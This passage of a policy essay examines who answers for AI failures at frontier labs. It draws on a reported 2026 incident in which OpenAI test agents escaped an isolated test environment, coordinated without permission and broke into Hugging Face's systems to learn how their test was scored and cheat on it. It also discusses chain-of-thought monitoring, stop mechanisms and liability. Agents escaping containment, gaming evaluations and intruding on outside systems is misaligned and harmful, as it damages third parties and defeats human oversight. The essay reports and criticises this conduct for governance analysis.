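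Under the change, managers would have as much to lose as they do now, but an outside check on their competence would go. That check matters more with AI, because a manager who cannot tell a good test of a model from a bad one will not supervise the model well, however much they stand to lose. Regulators could keep approving appointments in advance for the posts that control a firm's most consequential systems, and stop doing so where a mistake would be easy to reverse.

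## Leaders of frontier AI companies

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. If a British bank's software had done this, regulators could have looked up the manager responsible. The public knows a good deal about what OpenAI's agents did but much less about who made the decisions that allowed it.

### The decisions before the break-in

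While OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack computer systems, the agents escaped from an isolated test environment, reached the internet and got into Hugging Face's systems. They did this mainly to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), outside investigators found about 1,200 agents communicating without permission, and some 700 of them joined the attack.

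No human told the agents to do this. But DeBardeleben objects to saying the model went "rogue", because the agents were still pursuing the goal OpenAI had given them. People had chosen that goal, weakened the model's usual refusals and relied on a barrier that failed.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company ran the tests without the protections it uses in its public products. OpenAI later found that ChatGPT's normal setup could make the model more than 100 times less likely to attack outside systems during this test. It already used software on many training runs to check agents' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not use it on these tests. The current version of that software would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. Some of the tasks may also have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never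 been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other.

OpenAI staff had several warnings before the Hugging Face breach. In late May, an internal team saw agents leaving each other messages and using the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July, the agents' activity crashed a shared service. Staff repaired it and restarted the tests, but the leaders handling the problem did not understand what the messages meant. Within days, the agents were communicating again.

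It would be convenient to make scapegoats of the on-call staff, who had to decide quickly and may not have known what the other team had seen in May. Whoever decided to run the tests without monitoring had more time and could easily have chosen differently. If people's exposure to the consequences should match their control, information and time, that person should bear more of it than the on-call staff.

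### Who has answered for it

OpenAI admitted its role on 21 July and published a technical report in August. It also invited the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to investigate. Redwood Research explains that their agreement with OpenAI covered only the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. Nearly all their data came from a single week. The investigators could therefore explain why an agent joined the attack, but not why a manager had left the monitoring off. OpenAI's own account mentions "an internal team" and "the leaders responsible" without naming anyone.

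On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for misleading and endangering the public. He wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Bonta calls the hack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. Anthropic and Meta have disclosed that their models hacked real systems during tests, but that is a better reason to investigate them too than to excuse OpenAI.

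The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC as defendants, but no individuals. It also lists "Does 1-100", placeholders that would let the state add people or companies later.

A nonprofit group had already sued the same two OpenAI entities in September. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) quotes the group's argument that OpenAI is responsible for its agents' conduct. According to *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), the suit relies on a California law, in force since January 2026, that bars companies that developed or used an AI from arguing in their defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". The law prevents the company from using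 a responsibility gap as a defence, but it does not identify who inside the company was at fault.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, faces personal claims in other cases. The Florida Attorney General sued him and the company in June 2026 over harms from ChatGPT. He is also a defendant in Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), a private suit from April. Both began before the break-in. Even if he lost such a case, he might not have to pay. Delaware, where the OpenAI companies are incorporated, lets a company reimburse officers who acted in good faith and insure them against claims. British regulators, by contrast, forbid financial firms to pay their managers' fines.

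The company has lost time and money. It paused some training, put its largest planned training run on hold and moved staff to security work. Hugging Face, which had no say in the tests, had to deal with intruders who downloaded four of its private code repositories.

OpenAI fired three safety researchers in the autumn who had been involved in investigating the break-in, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). They allege that OpenAI punished them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers. *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (NPR, 2026) reports that OpenAI denies this and says they mishandled sensitive information. Outsiders cannot yet tell who is right, but any colleague who believes the researchers has a reason to keep quiet.

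### A person who can say no

Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who Can Say No?* that organisations give control away to AI, rather than AI taking it, and that they do so one delegation at a time until nobody is in a position to object. By their definition, an organisation has control only if someone in it can notice a serious problem, contest the decision behind it, halt the system and undo what it did. That person must also stand to lose something by failing to act.

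The last condition addresses an imbalance in most jobs. Someone who stops a test at night has to explain the delay to annoyed colleagues in the morning, but usually wouldn't have to explain letting it run. Someone with the authority to stop a system may therefore rarely do so.

The main proposal is to name the owner of each decision in a written record before anyone acts on it. The owner must be a person with defined authority, not a committee or a job title, and senior enough that naming them matters. The record also shows who supplied the evidence, who objected, and whether anyone could still stop the decision. It covers early choices, such as which tests to run and which incidents to treat as minor, because a release may be the last of hundreds of decisions. At OpenAI, such a record would have named the people who left the monitoring off and who restarted the tests in July.

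The pay and promotion of people who object should not depend on the decision going ahead. An independent supervisor would know their names, but the public would not. The public record would name any manager who overrode a warning. These protections follow the example of Toyota factories, where any worker can pull a cord to stop the production line without being punished. A record like this would make the dispute over the three researchers easier to settle, because a supervisor outside OpenAI would know what they had objected to and when.

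Reviews would judge the decision, not its result. A reviewer would ask whether the owner disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty, answered any warning in writing and avoided retaliating against the critic. This is conduct exposure, similar to the British test of whether a manager took reasonable steps. A reasonable decision that turned out badly would be defensible. If leaders were judged by results, they would behave like a surgeon who keeps his death rate low by refusing very sick patients.

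As under the British regime, luck would still affect who faces questions, because a review follows a serious bad outcome or a credible sign that the process failed. An owner could also answer every warning with a well-written paragraph and change nothing. Rosenbacke and colleagues partly anticipate this by asking companies to publish how many decisions changed after a challenge, though a company could inflate that number with trivial changes. They acknowledge that theory does not prove their measures would work, and they rely largely on comparisons with older institutions such as bank supervision.

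The collapse of Credit Suisse shows that giving a supervisor the power to stop something is not enough. The Swiss regulator had broad powers over the bank and had worried about it for years. It used many of those powers but never the strongest, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. Rosenbacke and colleagues want each AI company to have an internal supervisor who can halt certain actions, cannot be dismissed by the chief executive, and is paid from a fund shared by all the companies. That would protect the supervisor from the company but would not by itself give the supervisor anything to lose by waiting too long.

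### OpenAI's new reviews and safety cases

OpenAI has since changed its rules. Under its August plan, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is a valuable change because stopping no longer takes courage. Staff would now need a reason to continue, rather than a reason to interrupt, as the on-call staff did during the June test.

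In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI said it now reviews each model before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release. A central system can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are written arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

The reviews come before the decision, as Rosenbacke and colleagues recommend, and cover more than the final release. The 35-second stop is what they call technical control. Institutional control also requires someone with the information, authority, independence and time to order a stop. The first signs appeared at OpenAI in May, and it took about two months to understand them. The new monitoring might have shortened that delay, but a faster stop would not have.

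Safety cases have failed before when the people preparing them assumed the system was safe. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case was supposed to find this kind of danger. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave concluded that the people preparing the safety case had treated it as paperwork because the aircraft had flown for decades and they already believed it was safe. He criticised individuals by name as well as their organisations.

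A company that wants to release a model may make the same mistake. The remedy is to have someone who gains nothing from the release look for flaws in the safety case, and to hold the person who accepts the case accountable for ignoring a serious objection. The safety case makes this review much easier because it sets out what the company believed and why.

### Harm that nobody can pay for

Conduct exposure matters more for AI companies because their worst possible accidents could cost more than they own. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell analysed how people behave when they cannot pay for all the harm they might cause. They can lose no more than they own, so they have too little reason to prevent harm beyond that amount. They also take up dangerous activities too readily.

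The two invented bets from banking show how a limit on what an agent can pay changes which bet the agent prefers. Bet A usually gains a little but sometimes loses a lot, so it loses money on average, while bet B is sound. The agent repeats one of them until the first loss, which ends the job, so the agent pays towards exactly one loss. If the agent pays a full tenth of that loss, A brings the agent −1.1 on average and B brings 0.1, so the agent prefers B. If the agent can pay no more than 0.5, A brings 0.4, because the agent still expects to earn 0.9 before the loss. B still brings 0.1, because a tenth of its loss is only 0.05. The agent prefers the harmful bet whenever the limit is below 0.8, and at 0.8 both bets bring 0.1.

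The gap can be much larger for a company. Suppose a company worth $500 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the company's expected loss is only $500 million, because it cannot lose more than it is worth. It has no financial reason to spend more than $500 million to remove the risk, even though spending up to $10 billion would be worthwhile for society as a whole. A founder who owns 2% of the company has an expected loss of $10 million.

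A regulator can avoid part of this problem by penalising carelessness before any disaster. If the company faces a $2 billion fine for running dangerous tests without monitoring, and has a 50% chance of getting caught, its expected loss from leaving the monitoring off is $1 billion. That is twice what the threat of bankruptcy adds, and the company can afford to pay the fine. But the regulator needs to know which precautions matter, and some may not have been obvious before July 2026.

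### Insurance and penalties for near misses

A company that could not pay for a disaster has little reason to insure against it, because the premium would cover losses that would otherwise fall on other people. Several writers therefore propose making insurance compulsory. An insurer that might have to pay billions would want to inspect the company's tests and charge more if the testing was careless. But Shavell showed that the remedy depends on this inspection. If the insurer cannot tell careful companies from careless ones, it has to charge them the same, and a fully insured company has even less reason to take care.

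Nobody sells insurance against the loss of civilisation, and even much smaller disasters would cost more than insurers can pay. American nuclear operators partly solve this by sharing the cost. Each buys its own insurance, and if an accident costs more than that insurance covers, all of them contribute to a pool. The insurance and the pool together cover about $16 billion. This gives every operator a reason to worry about the others' safety. AI companies could share losses in the same way, although a few companies racing each other may be less willing to open their records than nuclear operators that serve different regions.

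In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that when an AI system causes modest harm in a way that could easily have been catastrophic, courts should add punitive damages for the larger risk, while the company can still afford to pay. Suppose each big training run has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in harm, which is an expected harm of $10 million. Suppose it also has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a smaller accident that reveals the same weakness. A $1 billion penalty for each smaller accident would give the company an expected penalty of $10 million per run, equal to the expected harm.

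The break-in at Hugging Face looks like the kind of case Weil has in mind, since the damage was limited and OpenAI called it a "warning shot". But a court would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened. If one expert puts it at 1 in 100,000 and another at 1 in 1,000, the right penalty is either $1 billion or $100 billion. A company could also spend its money preventing the small accidents that lead to penalties, without making a disaster less likely.

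Penalties for near misses may also discourage companies from looking for them. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues, eventually found four incidents in which its models had got into real organisations' systems. If each discovery had brought a billion-dollar penalty, Anthropic's leaders would have had a strong reason not to search. Lower penalties for incidents a company reports itself and heavy penalties for incidents it hides would help.

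### Personal liability for executives

The main argument for holding executives liable is that fining a company may not affect the person who chose the risk. Prison also deters people who are too rich to fear a fine, or who could never pay for the harm. British law already allows courts to imprison executives who recklessly cause a bank to fail.

An older American example is *United States v. Park* (1975), in which the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a company warehouse. He had delegated the cleaning, but he knew of earlier problems and had the authority to have them fixed. The court accepted that an executive who was powerless to prevent a violation would have a defence. The president was fined only $250, but the principle matches an executive's personal risk to their control reasonably well.

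Recent laws and bills on AI mostly target companies. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which became law in September 2025, allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer. That is a small amount for these companies, which the law defines as having more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Ohio's House Bill 469, from the same year, would go further by letting courts hold others liable if they deliberately left a company too poor to pay for harm caused by its AI. This addresses the judgment-proof problem directly, but does not cover companies that are unable to pay for other reasons.

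As filed in December 2025 for the 2026 session, Tennessee's Senate Bill 1493 would have made it a felony to knowingly train an AI to encourage suicide or to form emotional relationships with users. A law that applies to whoever "trains" a model could be easier to enforce against an engineer than against the chief executive who set the company's priorities. It might then create a moral crumple zone, in which staff take the blame instead of their leaders.

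Criminal liability that depends on what an executive knew can also reward ignorance. Some of the Robodebt officials avoided asking questions because the answers would have obliged them to act, and an AI executive who faced prison for ignoring a warning might prefer not to receive any. Avoiding warnings would be harder if the law required them to reach a named decision owner. An offence could then cover specific acts, such as hiding an incident from a regulator or restarting a test against a supervisor's order. A court can judge such acts without estimating the chance of a catastrophe.

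### Whether leaders already share the worst outcome

Threatening AI leaders with fines or prison may seem unnecessary, because an AI catastrophe would harm them too. A banker can ruin other people and stay rich, but an AI that escaped human control and killed everyone would also kill the leaders of the company that built it. On this view, the leaders of AI companies have more skin in the game than any builder under Hammurabi.

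The argument has some force. Suppose everyone would gain equally from advanced AI and had the same chance of dying from it. A leader's interests would then match everyone else's, so even one who cared only about himself would accept the same risk as anyone else, although his decision affected billions of people.

In practice, the leader of an AI company stands to gain more from building a powerful AI than an ordinary person does. Suppose the leader values his own life at 100 and would gain 5 in money, power and fame. An ordinary person values their own life at 100 too, but would gain only 1. The leader will accept up to a 5% chance that the AI kills everyone, and the ordinary person only 1%. If the risk is 2%, the leader sincerely thinks the gamble is worthwhile and stakes his own life on it, but most people would refuse.

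Leaders' private gains are hard to measure from outside and may not come only from the companies they run. According to ArcaMax, a campaign coalition complained to California's attorney general that Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and two others held shares in Cerebras, which does business with OpenAI. The coalition calls this evidence of self-dealing. This is an opponent's allegation, and owning the shares would not show that anyone took risks with safety because of them.

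Leaders also disagree with others about how likely a catastrophe is. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that tests its alignment methods, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. A leader who thought it was 1% would see much less reason to slow down. A penalty has little effect on someone who does not expect to suffer it, as with the bank chiefs who kept their shares in 2008. Bankers who misjudge risk tend to lose their money and jobs eventually, but if AI killed everyone, nobody would be left to learn from the mistake or replace the leaders who made it.

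When several companies can each take a risk, the most optimistic leader may decide for everyone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) describe this in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Suppose a project is too dangerous, and each of five leaders independently has a 20% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one goes ahead is about 67%.

Competition can push a leader to continue even when they see the danger clearly. Suppose five companies each add 2 percentage points to the risk of a catastrophe, and each leader gains 5 by continuing and loses 100 if the catastrophe happens. The table shows how one leader fares on average.

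| | The other four continue | The other four stop |
|---|---|---|
| The leader continues | −5 | +3 |
| The leader stops | −8 | 0 |

The leader does better by continuing, whatever the others do. Yet all five would be better off if they all stopped, because each would get 0 instead of −5. The prospect of dying gives them a good reason to want an agreement but not enough reason to stop alone.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the industry must improve its most capable models more slowly, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. Amodei also acknowledged that a perceived need to stay ahead of China limits how much companies in democracies can slow down. On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman, also of OpenAI, proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human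 control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

A leader risks little by proposing an agreement that rivals may never sign, so the proposal is weak evidence of what he would give up. Amodei's announcement the same day is somewhat stronger evidence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he said that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, though no incident had forced it to. Anthropic did this without waiting for its rivals, which one would not predict from the table. Delay is expensive for Anthropic, which agreed to spend up to $517 billion on computing in eleven months, according to an estimate cited by Rosenbacke and colleagues.

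But a six-week delay gives up far less than stopping would. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Fear of a shared catastrophe may have helped persuade Amodei to accept a delay that no court or regulator had imposed. But that fear gives leaders little reason to prevent smaller harms, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, because they can expect to keep their fortunes and jobs afterward.
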